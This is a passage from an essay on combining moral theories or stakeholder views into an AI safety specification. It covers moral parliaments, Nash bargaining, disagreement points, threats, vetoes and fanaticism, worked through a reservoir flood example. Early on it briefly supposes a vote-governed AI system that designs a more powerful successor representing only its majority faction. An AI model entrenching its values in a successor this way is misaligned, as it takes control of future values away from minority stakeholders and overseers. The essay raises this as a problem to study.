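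If Theory I has two-thirds of the credence, any normalisation that treats the two theories alike makes C and D tie. The Nash rule gives C a probability of only 1/4, or 1/3 if it weights the theories by their numbers of delegates, so D wins the vote. The parliament therefore isn't just another way of normalising, although this result depends on the choice of disagreement point, which the contributors disputed.

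One contributor described an AI system whose values combine several value systems by something like a vote, and which is designing a more powerful successor. A majority could vote for a successor that represents only the majority. The contributor said that participants in two Boston workshops found no voting system that reliably prevented this. The same could happen when stakeholders vote on who can vote on the next version of a safety specification, though the contributor didn't discuss that case.

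Ecoffet and Lehman built a voting system into AI agents that learn by trial and error. Each theory had a limited number of votes to cast for or against the agent's actions and was trained to cast them to its own advantage. In one test, the agent could push a man in front of a runaway trolley, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. Utilitarianism ranked pushing highest, while a theory that counts only harms the agent causes ranked doing nothing highest. Diverting the trolley was the obvious compromise, but apart from minor glitches the agent never chose it, because the theory with more credence used all its votes on its top option. When the theories were trained without information about which opponent they faced, the agent sometimes chose the compromise. The experiment doesn't refute the moral parliament, because the theories could not make binding deals, but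 it shows that giving each theory votes is not enough to ensure compromise.

The *Moral Parliament Tool*, an online tool from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lets users choose worldviews, give each a number of delegates and select charitable projects. The tool scores every project on every worldview, and the user picks the rule for combining the scores. Rethink Priorities filled one parliament with delegates based roughly on a 2019 survey of the effective altruism community, in which about two-thirds of respondents identified as utilitarians. My Favourite Theory gave the money to reducing global catastrophic risks. MEC divided it between shrimp welfare and AI risk, and ranked choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Nash bargaining spread the money most widely, as did a rule that gives each worldview its own share of the budget.

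The tool therefore makes the parliament precise by having the user supply the missing part, and the results depend heavily on what the user chooses. Its developers also had trouble representing theories with absolute prohibitions, because the tool counts everything that matters in a worldview as adding to or subtracting from a total.

### Delegates who know the rules

Rethink Priorities suggests that the number of delegates can also reflect how much weight different stakeholders should get. Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues develop this idea in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*. People state their general values, experts judge how well each project serves those values, and the tool simulates the deliberation. In an example with six invented participants and five COVID-19 projects, MEC allocates the whole budget to vaccine research, while the bargaining methods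 fund several projects but give nothing to enforcing mask mandates. Clatterbuck and colleagues don't know which method real participants would find fairest, and propose asking them.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses directing an AI system with a parliament of simulated stakeholders who have different values and who deliberate, negotiate and vote. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a part of the parliament that is uncertain could ask human stakeholders for help.

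The hidden rule no longer works when delegates represent people instead of theories. If the operators have 60 delegates and know that the most votes will win, they can vote for A and have no reason to bargain. A designer could still deceive simulated delegates, but the people they represent would want to know how the system decides. Outsiders also couldn't audit a secret rule, and being open to audit is one of the main attractions of an explicit safety specification. These points about stakeholders are inferences from Newberry and Ord's remark that real delegates would notice.

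An open lottery is one alternative. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) studies two voting methods that encourage compromise even when everyone knows the rules and votes tactically. One applies the Nash rule to the options' chances of winning. The other is a new method called MaxParC, in which voters rate each option from 0 to 100. A voter who rates an option 13 will approve it if fewer than 13% of voters don't. The method works out who approves what, draws one ballot at random, and selects the most widely approved option among those approved on that ballot. If everyone gives a compromise a positive rating and no other option has as much approval, the compromise is certain to win. Voters can therefore support a compromise without the risk of being the only ones to give way.

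Heitzig and Simmons tested the two methods in over 2.5 million simulated decisions. Average satisfaction was about 61% with both, compared with 67% for most of the majority methods, on a scale where a voter's worst option is 0% and the best is 100%. That seems a modest loss in return for protecting minorities, but the results come from simulated voters. Chance also played a large part, since the most likely option under MaxParC won with a probability of only about 65% on average. Heitzig and Simmons think such methods are best suited to everyday decisions, where good and bad luck even out. Choosing a flood specification is not an everyday decision. Each specification in the draw would also have to be safe enough on its own, as with the Nash rule's lotteries.

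Groups that make many decisions may not need a lottery. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) study rules under which 20% of the voters, if they always agree, get their way on at least about 20% of decisions. The paper suggests that such rules could simulate a moral parliament's bargaining.

### Delegates who can change their minds

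A delegate for utilitarianism can make deals but remains a utilitarian. Some of the LessWrong contributors considered letting delegates persuade one another, but one objected that this would complicate the model and hinder clear mathematical reasoning. Human stakeholders, however, can change their minds for good reasons. A resident may learn that a thinner flood margin is safer than she thought, or an operator may learn what the last flood did to the houses downstream.

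Some evidence from AI systems suggests that a panel's make-up affects its members' final positions. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) ran two debates about a medical dilemma, each with six personas played by language models. The facts were the same, but the second panel had a Kantian and a legal adviser in place of a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist. The discussion shifted towards moral injury, legal risk and public trust, and all four personas who took part in both debates changed their final positions. The personas were not people, and two debates are very few, but the result suggests that whoever invites the stakeholders has influence that doesn't show up in the vote count. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise a related worry that groups with an outsized voice in society can also dominate human panels. They present their tool as a complement to human deliberation.

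Deliberation can also produce new options. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a language model that drafted a "group statement" from opinions that group members had expressed separately. *KITA AI* (2026) presents a system of several language models that examines why stakeholders disagree about a policy instead of taking a majority vote. Newberry and Ord's delegates may also propose new options, but the person imagining the delegates has to think of them. At the reservoir, the operators know when power sells for the most, and the residents know when the river is most dangerous. If those times differ, the two groups could write a specification that lowers the water only in the dangerous months, which neither might have proposed alone.

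## What counts as failing to agree

The Nash rule measures gains from the disagreement point, or fallback, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the disagreement point rules out any option that some party finds worse than the fallback, and that it strengthens the position of a party with little to lose from a breakdown, because that party can more easily hold out.

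Both effects are large at the reservoir. With equal weights and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the rule selects specification B. Suppose instead that the residents would get 0.6 if the talks failed, while the operators would still get 0. A is then out of contention, since it gives the residents nothing. A lottery that selects B with probability q and C otherwise gives the operators 0.7q and the residents 1 − 0.3q, so the product of the gains is

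0.7q × (0.4 − 0.3q)

This is highest when q is 2/3, so the rule selects B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. The residents' expected utility rises from 0.7 to 0.8, and the operators' falls from 0.7 to about 0.47. If the residents would get 1 without an agreement, only C remains.

More generally, B is certain as long as the residents' fallback is no higher than 0.4. Above that, each increase of 0.06 moves ten percentage points of probability from B to C, even though both sides' views of the specifications and their equal weights stay the same.

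An employer and a union know roughly what they would each lose in a strike, but moral theories don't really negotiate, so they have no comparable fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest picking whichever fallback, or "disagreement point", makes the method give satisfactory answers. Lloyd argues in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* that the disagreement point should instead follow from the idea that motivates the method. That seems right, because a disagreement point chosen because its results look good can't then count as a reason to trust those results.

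### Each party's worst outcome

The point (0, 0) combines the operators' worst result with the residents'. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the anti-utopia point. It need not be achievable, and at the reservoir no specification or lottery gives both sides 0. The rule therefore measures gains from an impossible outcome.

The disagreement point also depends on which options are listed. Specification D, which nobody would choose, is worth −9 to the operators and 0 to the residents. If the designers set the disagreement point at each side's worst result among all the options, adding D moves it to (−9, 0).

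| Specification | Gains from (0, 0) | Product | Gains from (−9, 0) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 0 | 10 and 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.49 | 9.7 and 0.7 | 6.79 |
| C | 0 and 1 | 0 | 9 and 1 | 9 |

C now wins, and no lottery between B and C does better. When gains are measured from such a low point, moving from B to C reduces the operators' gain by only about 7% and increases the residents' gain by about 43%. D distorted the normalised sums in the same way.

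The same thing happens to Abdullah, who was choosing between grant applications. On Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's figures, the three serious applications give a disagreement point of 10 on the view that counts all sentient creatures and 0 on the view that counts only humans. With these three options, the Nash rule funds the disease eradication scheme. Adding the rat study, which is worth −50 on the first view and 0 on the second, makes the Nash products 600 for cash transfers and 585 for eradication, so Abdullah funds cash transfers instead.

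Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to look for the worst results only on the Pareto frontier. That excludes D and the rat study, but not E.

### Drawing lots

Another candidate is the random dictator point, where a lottery weighted by credence picks which theory decides. A person could at least do this. In the reservoir case, with equal weights, this point is the coin toss between A and C, and the rule selects B.

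Unequal weights enter the calculation twice, as the odds of the lottery and as exponents in the Nash product. If the operators have 60% of the weight, the rule still selects B with certainty when the disagreement point is (0, 0), but it gives A a probability of about 12% when the disagreement point is the random dictator point of (0.6, 0.4).

The lottery is also incomplete when a theory ranks more than one option first. The prohibition on pork that Kira half believes in permits linguine and curry equally. If the prohibition won the draw, the lottery wouldn't settle which she ate, although the choice matters a great deal on the view that gives clams moral weight.

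Lloyd objects that this fallback penalises risk-averse theories. His example is a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose that giving h% of the money to health is worth √(h/100) on the health theory, which makes that theory risk-averse, while the other theory is risk-neutral. On the health theory, a 60% chance of the whole budget is then worth 0.6, the same as 36% of the budget for certain. The health theory's bargainer will therefore accept any share above 36% to avoid the draw, and ends up with about half the money. If the disagreement point is instead each theory's worst outcome, the share is lower, at about 43%. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should affect how the donor divides the money.

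The effect is familiar among people and probably worse there, though Lloyd doesn't discuss this. A family that a flood would ruin cannot risk the talks failing, so it will settle for less than a company that can survive a bad year.

### Doing nothing

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention doing nothing as a possible fallback. This generally favours theories that consist mainly of prohibitions over theories that demand action. In the trolley case, where pushing George onto the track would save two strangers, doing nothing is what the theory against pushing requires. No deal could improve on that by that theory's standards, so George is safe even if the theory has only 1% of the credence. A theory that requires pushing has no similar protection under this fallback.

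It can also favour selfishness. A donor who does nothing keeps the money, which is the best outcome for an egoist and close to the worst for a utilitarian.

### Shares in a moral marketplace

Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Lloyd, propose a fallback based on ownership. In their moral marketplace theory, each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. The disagreement point is what happens if each spends their share alone.

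Lloyd's version, the property rights theory, explains the reasoning behind this. Any society has too little of most things to satisfy everyone, and one way to cope is to settle who owns what and then let people trade. With full information, two owners will trade only if both expect to gain. A person torn between moral theories also has limited money and time, so the same arrangement might work among that person's theories.

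The simplest case is Lloyd's example Torn Up, in which Jane chooses between deworming pills and soup kitchens. Neither charity helps or hinders the other, so the two representatives have nothing to offer each other, and Jane again gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. A theory's attitude to risk makes no difference because the outcome doesn't depend on chance.

Jane splits her money in proportion to her credences because the method gave each representative a proportional share at the start. The result therefore won't do much to persuade anyone who doubts that 60% credence in a theory entitles it to 60% of the money. But unlike the anti-utopia point, this starting point has a rationale.

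Contracts matter in another case, Procreation. Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which it is gravely wrong to create anyone. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme, or bed nets against malaria. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her money that go to each. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that the choiceworthiness of her donations is

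CW₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m on total utilitarianism

CW₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m on anti-natalism

If the representatives act alone, half the money goes to fertility and half to contraception. The two programmes cancel out, and the result is worth 0 on both theories, the same as throwing the money away. The Nash rule then maximises

(3m + 10(f − c)) × (3m − 10(f − c)) = 9m² − 100(f − c)²

The product is highest when f and c are equal and m is as large as possible, so all the money goes to bed nets and each representative gains 3.

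The representatives need a binding contract to cooperate, even if each knows what the other wants. Whatever the anti-natalist does, the utilitarian loses 5 by withdrawing her half from the fertility programme and gains only 1.5 by spending it on bed nets. The anti-natalist is in the same position. Derek Parfit called this kind of situation an Each-We Dilemma, because each party does the best it can alone, but together they do worse than they could have.

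Plant (2022) warns in *Wheeling and dealing*, an early version of the theory, that a compromise may fail when the shares are very unequal. A representative with £1,000 might put up with some interference from one with £1 rather than give up a favourite project. In the procreation case, for example, if Jane's credence in utilitarianism is 80%, the result without a deal is worth 6 on utilitarianism and −6 on anti-natalism. Giving everything to bed nets is worth only 3 on each, so the utilitarian refuses. But a partial deal that gives 56% of the money to fertility and 44% to bed nets is better on both theories than no deal, since it is worth about 6.9 on utilitarianism and −4.3 on anti-natalism.

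The marketplace also limits how much a demanding theory can require. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a man who has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car but could use the money to save a child's life. He mostly believes in common-sense morality, which permits either choice, but he has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must donate the money. Both views permit donating, and buying the car is seriously wrong on Singer's, so any method that picks the morally safest option would require him to donate everything. In the marketplace, Singer's representative controls only a share of the savings and has nothing to offer for the rest. If the man has 10% credence in Singer's view, he has to give 10%. He may give more, because the common-sense representative is indifferent.

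### When there is nothing to divide

The choice of whether to push George onto the track can't be divided into shares. For choices like this, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative lottery tickets instead of a share of the resources. Each representative's chance of making the decision equals the credence in their theory, and the representatives can agree before the draw on what the winner will do.

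They apply this to the flooding quarry, a case they call Mining Safari, in which the decision-maker can also leave both shafts unblocked.

| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Without a contract, Singer's representative would block the canaries' shaft and Kagan's would block the giraffes' shaft. The draw is therefore worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 on Singer's view and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 on Kagan's. If both promise to block neither shaft, the result is worth 16 and 8. Both gain, and this is also the Nash solution. (In the story, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive if neither shaft is blocked, which would make the values 18 and 9. The verdict is the same.)

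No contract can help both sides in the trolley case, so the lottery over George's life goes ahead. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about such lotteries, and leave open whether to keep them or to perform the act that the lottery is most likely to select. Their argument for performing that act is that a theory of what to do under moral uncertainty should produce a definite plan, and a lottery does not.

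Lloyd makes the lottery less all-or-nothing when a person has several indivisible things to give away, by holding a separate draw for each. If a foundation has 1,000 equal grants and 60% credence in one theory, a single draw would give all the grants to one side, but separate draws would almost certainly award between 55% and 65% of them as that theory recommends. The more finely the resource divides, the closer the result comes to a proportional split.

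When a choice is indivisible, as with a single specification for a reservoir, the lottery tickets are the same as the random dictator point, so Lloyd's objection to that point also applies to his own rule. A risk-averse party will again accept poor terms to avoid the draw, because the marketplace protects such a party only when there is something to divide.

Lloyd also replaces the Nash rule with one that can include parties who only rank the options. The new rule first lists the Pareto-optimal deals that every party finds at least as good as the disagreement point. Each party then scores a deal by the fraction of the list that the party considers no better than that deal, and the rule picks the deal whose lowest score is highest. This formula doesn't use utilities, but its result still depends on the fallback. At the reservoir, without lotteries and with a disagreement point of (0, 0), all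 three specifications are on the list. B wins because its lowest score is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for A and C. If the residents' fallback rises to 0.6, A drops off the list, and B and C tie with a lowest score of 1/2 each.

### Real fallbacks for people

Plant also considers disagreements that end with the stronger theory overpowering the weaker one and doing as it likes, which would turn the bargain into My Favourite Theory. Plant replies that this should be rare, since the weaker theory could refuse to cooperate later, when the stronger one needs its help.

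When stakeholders disagree about an AI system, some may overpower others, but several other outcomes are also possible. The table compares four fallbacks for the reservoir, with equal weights. None of the works on moral uncertainty makes this comparison, and the utilities for the fallbacks are invented.

| If there is no agreement | Operators get | Residents get | The Nash rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
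| Equal shares: A and C apply in alternate years | 0.5 | 0.5 | B |
| No deployment: engineers go on running the reservoir cautiously by hand | 0 | 0.6 | B with probability 2/3, C with 1/3 |
| Current law: the operators do whatever the law permits | 0.6 | 0.2 | B with probability 81%, A with 19% |
| Unilateral deployment: the developer installs A anyway | 1 | 0 | A |

With the same two groups and the same three specifications, the result ranges from a good chance of C to certainty of A, depending on the disagreement point. Whoever sets that point may have more influence than whoever sets the weights.

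No deployment is the natural fallback for the designs that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, because the verifier can't approve any output until there is a specification. It also respects consent, because it leaves nobody worse off than before. But that assumes nothing else changes in the meantime. If a rival company is about to install its own system upstream, the residents' real alternative may be much worse than 0.6.

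As a fallback, current law has the advantage that anyone can look it up, and in a democracy the residents had some say in it. It works least well for the newest technology, because legislators could not have set limits for systems they hadn't imagined. It can also move the dispute to the legislature, since a company that expects to bargain over specifications has good reason to lobby for a weaker law first.

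Equal shares come closest to the moral marketplace. They work well when what is in dispute can be divided, such as a budget for computing power or hours of access to a system. For a flood margin, they mean taking turns, and a year under A may do damage that a year under C doesn't repair. Equal shares also require someone to decide who the owners are.

Without an agreement, the most accurate prediction is often that the developer will deploy unilaterally. A developer who can ship a product without anyone's permission doesn't need to bargain, and the parties to any consultation know this. If the disagreement point is supposed to describe what would happen, it should be unilateral deployment, and the Nash rule then gives the residents nothing. So accuracy can't be the only test of a disagreement point when the bargainers are people.

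### The status quo veto

Suppose the reservoir already runs under C and will continue to unless both sides agree to a change. The disagreement point is then (0, 1). B would leave the residents 0.3 worse off, so it is ruled out, as is any lottery that includes A or B. The residents have a veto regardless of their weight, even if it is only 1%.

A party can have this power without being perfectly content. If the designers rule out lotteries, the residents can block B whenever their fallback is worth more than 0.7, which leaves C as the only specification.

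Whether the veto is a fault depends on what it protects. If C keeps the river out of people's homes, it seems right to make the operators persuade the residents before changing it. But the rule protects a long-standing policy whether or not it is just, so operators who had run the reservoir under A for decades, to the residents' disadvantage, could also veto a change.

Payments allow a party with a veto to accept compensation instead of blocking a change. If moving from C to B is worth $4 million to the operators and costs the residents $1 million, both sides gain from the move if the operators pay the residents any amount between those two figures. The Nash rule again splits the $3 million surplus equally, so the operators pay $2.5 million. If the fallback were B, the operators would pay nothing to keep it, so the fallback determines who has to pay whom for a change.

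### Threats

Parties can also influence the disagreement point, which so far has been outside their control. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the bargaining problem to include threats. Each side first declares what it will do if there is no agreement, and the outcome of carrying out both threats serves as the disagreement point.

A good threat hurts the other side more than it hurts the one who makes it. Suppose the fallback at the reservoir is to alternate between A and C, so that each side would get 0.5 and the rule selects B. The operators then announce that if the talks fail, they will keep the reservoir full throughout the wet season. After fines, this would be worth 0.4 to the operators and −1 to the residents, instead of 0.5 to each. With a disagreement point of (0.4, −1), the rule selects A with a probability of about 71% and B otherwise. The operators' expected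 utility rises from 0.7 to 0.91, and the residents' falls from 0.7 to 0.2. If the residents give in, the operators never have to carry out the threat.

When the disagreement point is each side's worst result, the residents can weaken the operators' position without threatening anyone, by proposing specification D.

The marketplace theory leaves less room for threats, because it bases the fallback on what each representative sincerely recommends, and a threat is an act that its maker would not otherwise want to perform. In Procreation, the anti-natalist's spending does undo the utilitarian's work, but the anti-natalist would fund contraception even if there were nobody to influence by doing so.

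John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that dividing benefits according to "threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. In his earlier *Justice as Fairness* (1958), he instead imagines self-interested people who are equal enough in power that none can dominate the rest. Each proposes principles for judging complaints about their shared practices. They know that the same principles will bind everyone in future circumstances that nobody can foresee, so nobody can tailor a principle to their own position. He expects them to start from equality and to accept an inequality only if it works to everyone's advantage.

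The company that operates the reservoir could still take part, since Rawls lets "person" cover business firms as well as individuals. In this case, his account resembles a bargain that starts from equal shares. Taking turns gives each side 0.5, and the parties may move from that arrangement to B because both do better under it. The threat to fill the reservoir plays no part, since Rawls assumes that no party has the power to make it effective. This makes his account difficult for a designer to use, because a designer has to deal with parties as they are.

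David Gauthier's answer was to keep the bargaining but restrict what people may bargain with. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the bargainers know their own talents and resources, unlike the people in Rawls's later theory, who choose principles without knowing who they are. But they may not use anything they gained by making others worse off than they would have been without any dealings between them, so a robber can't bargain with what he stole. Gauthier's reason, quoted in Lehning's *Right Constraints?*, is that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position".

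This rules out the operators' threat, because carrying it out would make the residents worse off than if the operators had never existed. The baseline without any dealings would be a river with no dam, where floods are frequent and nobody sells power. If that is worth −0.5 to each side, the rule selects B. However, the baseline is hard to determine for a dam that has stood for a century, since many of the houses downstream exist only because of the dam. Gauthier's bargainers can also be very unequal, and someone with little to offer the others can expect to gain little from the agreement.

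Lehning argues that unfairness in the initial position is likely to carry through the bargaining into the outcome, so Gauthier has to give people rights before they bargain rather than derive those rights from the agreement. Likewise, anyone who uses the Nash rule to choose a specification has to defend the starting point on other grounds, because the rule only divides the gains from cooperation.

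### Limits instead of starting points

Constraints on the agreement can also protect a party, without raising its disagreement point. Ray and Vohra (2024) study bargains in which groups of parties could break away and do better by themselves. Their solution subtracts each party's disagreement point from its payoff, as Nash's does, but treats the threats of breakaway groups only as constraints, which exclude any agreement that gives a group less than it could get alone.

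The difference changes the result in the reservoir case, although applying it to the rights of a single party is an inference. Suppose the residents have a legal right to a level of safety worth 0.6 to them. If that right is part of the disagreement point, the rule selects C with a probability of one-third, as before. If the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the right is only a constraint, B already satisfies it, so the rule selects B with certainty. As a constraint, the right guarantees the residents a minimum but doesn't strengthen their claim to anything above it.

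This seems the better treatment for safety requirements, because a resident who insists on a maximum flood risk is usually stating a limit rather than making an opening bid. A designer could set such limits separately, keep them out of the subtraction, and measure gains from a modest fallback such as equal shares. The limits could still conflict, and a high enough limit amounts to a veto. For example, setting the residents' limit at 1 leaves only C.

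Fixing the fallback before anyone has drafted a specification can leave the parties less room to manipulate it. Nobody can then lower a rival's starting point by proposing something like D, and it is harder for the parties to tell which fallback will favour them. This borrows Rawls's idea of committing to principles before knowing how they will apply. But the parties might fail to agree on the fallback too, and would then need another one. At some point a court, a regulator or a legislature has to decide what happens in the meantime.

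## When one party dominates the result

Threats and vetoes give a party power through the fallback. Under a weighted sum, a party with a tiny weight can gain as much power by holding that the stakes are enormous. This is known as the problem of fanaticism.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. She has read that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any one time, more than a billion for every human. (The 2019 draft gives a ratio at least a hundred times higher, apparently by mistake.) Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a million that insects are sentient, and that if they are, each matters a thousandth as much as a person. The insects' expected weight is then that of 10 billion people, more than the human population. Under MEC, she should devote nearly all her time, money and energy to a project she is almost sure is worthless.

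### Infinite and incomparable claims

Some theories hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is worth 9.99 (10 for the lives minus 0.01 for the lie), and 1% in an absolutist view on which lying is never permissible. If we represent absolute wrongness as minus infinity, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is also minus infinity, and it would be even if Doug's credence in absolutism were one in a trillion.

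Doug should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten people die is absolutely wrong, and in views on which each option is infinitely right. The sum of positive and negative infinity is undefined, so every option's expected choiceworthiness is undefined and MEC can't rank the options.

The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested either accepting the verdict against lying or giving absolutist theories zero or infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both. Zero credence means being certain that no evidence could change one's mind, but Doug can easily imagine such evidence, such as all his intellectual peers coming to accept absolutism after long reflection. Their main reply is that factual uncertainty raises the same problem, since nobody can be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven. They think a solution for factual uncertainty will probably work for moral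 uncertainty too.

They also suggest treating absolutism as only a ranking, with no quantities to add up, or putting the two theories on a different common scale. The calculation above assumes that saving a life has the same value in both theories. If a lie is equally bad in both instead, then on the figures MacAskill and colleagues use, saving the ten people outweighs the lie by 99 units under utilitarianism, and under absolutism lives matter only as a tie-breaker. If Doug is unsure which scale is right, lying wins as long as his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism, which makes it about 0.01%. This gives the intuitive answer, but only by comparing two tiny credences that nobody could estimate reliably.

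A theory with very little credence can also dominate the result by making options incomparable. Suppose someone has 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a view on which there is no fact about how one person's wellbeing compares with another's. She can save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. A natural approach is to try every assignment of values consistent with the second view, and to rank one option above the other only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. But one consistent assignment gives preventing the headache a value of a trillion and saving the lives a value of 1, so she can't rank saving the lives above preventing the headache. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by normalising each assignment to the same variance as utilitarianism before adding the two theories' credence-weighted values. This shrinks the trillion enough that saving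 the lives has the higher expected value under every assignment.

### What normalisation and bargaining prevent

Under range normalisation, a party with 1% of the weight can shift the comparison between two options by at most 0.01, so it can change the result only when the others are, on balance, nearly indifferent. This protection depends on normalising over the options at hand. On a scale that covers every possible decision, a tiny credence in absolutism can still determine the result, as it did for Sophie with the murderer at her door.

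Normalisation also hides real differences in stakes. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, imagines someone evenly split between Peter Singer's demanding view of what the rich owe the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is to take it easy. Far more seems to be at stake if Singer is right, but normalisation gives the two views equal weight.

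Another approach is to keep the common scale and put a ceiling on it. Baker gives the example of a person with 99.999% credence in a moderate theory and 0.001% in a fanatical one. The first option is worth 10 on the moderate theory and 5 on the fanatical one, and the second is worth 5 and 1,000,000. MEC scores the options at about 10 and 15, so the fanatical theory wins. If the figures first pass through a curve that levels off at 100, the scores are about 10 and 5, and the moderate theory wins. But the same curve makes stakes of 10,000 and 100,000 almost equal. Baker adds that someone unsure about ethics should also be unsure whether the ceiling is justified. If she gives any weight to the rule without a ceiling, the enormous numbers may dominate the result again.

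The Nash rule resists fanaticism because its result doesn't depend on the scale of each party's utilities. In a case like George's, a theory with 1% credence gets only a 1% chance of its favourite option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that the available utilities are bounded, so their model excludes infinite claims such as Doug's absolutism without solving the problem they raise.

### How one party can dominate a bargain

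Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash rule can still let a low-credence theory decide. Suppose there are two options, a₁ and a₂, and lotteries between them. Theory 1 prefers a₁ and theory 2 prefers a₂. In the notation of the Nash formula, the rule selects a₂ with certainty if

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(a₂) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

For example, suppose theory 1 has 99% credence and assigns a value of 1 to a₁ and 0 to a₂. Theory 2 has 1% credence and assigns 0 to a₁ and 1 to a₂. The disagreement point has a value of −1000 on theory 1 and −0.1 on theory 2.

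| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p₂/p₁ | Theory 2's credence divided by theory 1's | 0.0101 |
| u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂) | How much better a₁ is than a₂ on theory 1 | 1 |
| u₁(a₂) − u₁(d) | How much better a₂ is than no agreement on theory 1 | 1000 |
| u₂(a₂) − u₂(d) | How much better a₂ is than no agreement on theory 2 | 1.1 |
| u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁) | How much better a₂ is than a₁ on theory 2 | 1 |

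The right-hand side is 1/1000 × 1.1/1 = 0.0011. Since 0.0101 is larger, the rule selects a₂, the best option according to a theory that is 99% likely to be false. The Nash products are about 934 for a₂ and 913 for a₁.

As before, the result depends on the percentage change in each theory's gain. Moving one percentage point of probability from a₂ to a₁ raises theory 1's gain from 1000 to 1000.01, or 0.001%, and lowers theory 2's gain from 1.1 to 1.09, or about 0.9%. Theory 2's percentage change is roughly 900 times as large, but theory 1 has only 99 times as much credence, so theory 2 gets its favourite with certainty. It would still do so if its credence were 0.11%.

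Theory 2 dominates because having no agreement would be far worse on theory 1, not because the stakes are unusually high on theory 2. The gap between the two options is 1 on both theories. If the disagreement point were worth −1000 on theory 2 as well, the rule would select a₁ with certainty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that theory 1 has a very weak bargaining position, and add that this explanation won't reassure anyone who already finds fanaticism objectionable.

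They don't know whether real cases meet the condition, because that depends on the disagreement point. Heiyau's case may well not meet it. If her common-sense view ranks the insect project no higher than the fallback, theory 1 gains nothing from the project, and the project's Nash product is zero. A moral parliament that falls back on a lottery among its delegates also protects the majority. With 99 of 100 delegates, theory 1 can expect 0.99 without a deal, so its delegates would never agree to a₂. Baker counts moral parliaments among the non-fanatical rivals to MEC, which is right for this kind of parliament, but one that bargained from a worse fallback could be fanatical.

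### Is fanaticism a mistake?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not sure that fanaticism is a fault. Someone almost certain of consequentialism might reasonably refuse to kill one person for a somewhat greater good, because of a lingering suspicion that killing is gravely wrong. A theory with very little credence would then determine the choice, but most people would call the refusal cautious.

The best argument for tolerating fanaticism concerns what we must accept to avoid it. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. The next ticket gives 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and barely lowers the chance of getting it. After 50,000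 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

Anyone who evaluates these trades must accept one of three unattractive positions:

- **Recklessness.** For any sure benefit, however good, and any chance, however small, some large enough reward makes the gamble better.
- **Timidity.** Sometimes no increase in a reward, however large, can justify a tiny reduction in the chance of getting it.
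- **Non-transitivity.** One ticket can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

Timidity usually comes from a ceiling on value. How close the world is to a ceiling may depend on how much good has happened in distant places or the remote past, so facts that nobody can affect might change what someone should do today. To show that recklessness also has strange results, Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain, correctly, that an infinitely good outcome is impossible. If they are reckless, they will probably spend almost everything on looking for one when they could have built a utopia.

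On the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, an undecided person's utility function is a weighted sum of the utility functions of the theories she finds credible. If even one of those theories has no upper limit on value, neither does the sum, so any credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless. Since the theorem was originally about people, it also implies that one reckless stakeholder with a positive weight could make a whole group reckless. Beckstead and Thomas do not discuss groups, but they say that one could treat the result about theories as an objection to using expected utility theory for moral uncertainty.

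Philosophers disagree about fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, defends preferring a tiny chance of trillions of blissful lives to the certainty of saving one life. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, objects to giving up a sure way of saving a moderate number of lives for research that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Anyone who rejects fanaticism should say which of the trilemma's other two unattractive options they accept, though the trilemma doesn't show that fanaticism is correct.

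### Discarding extreme evaluations

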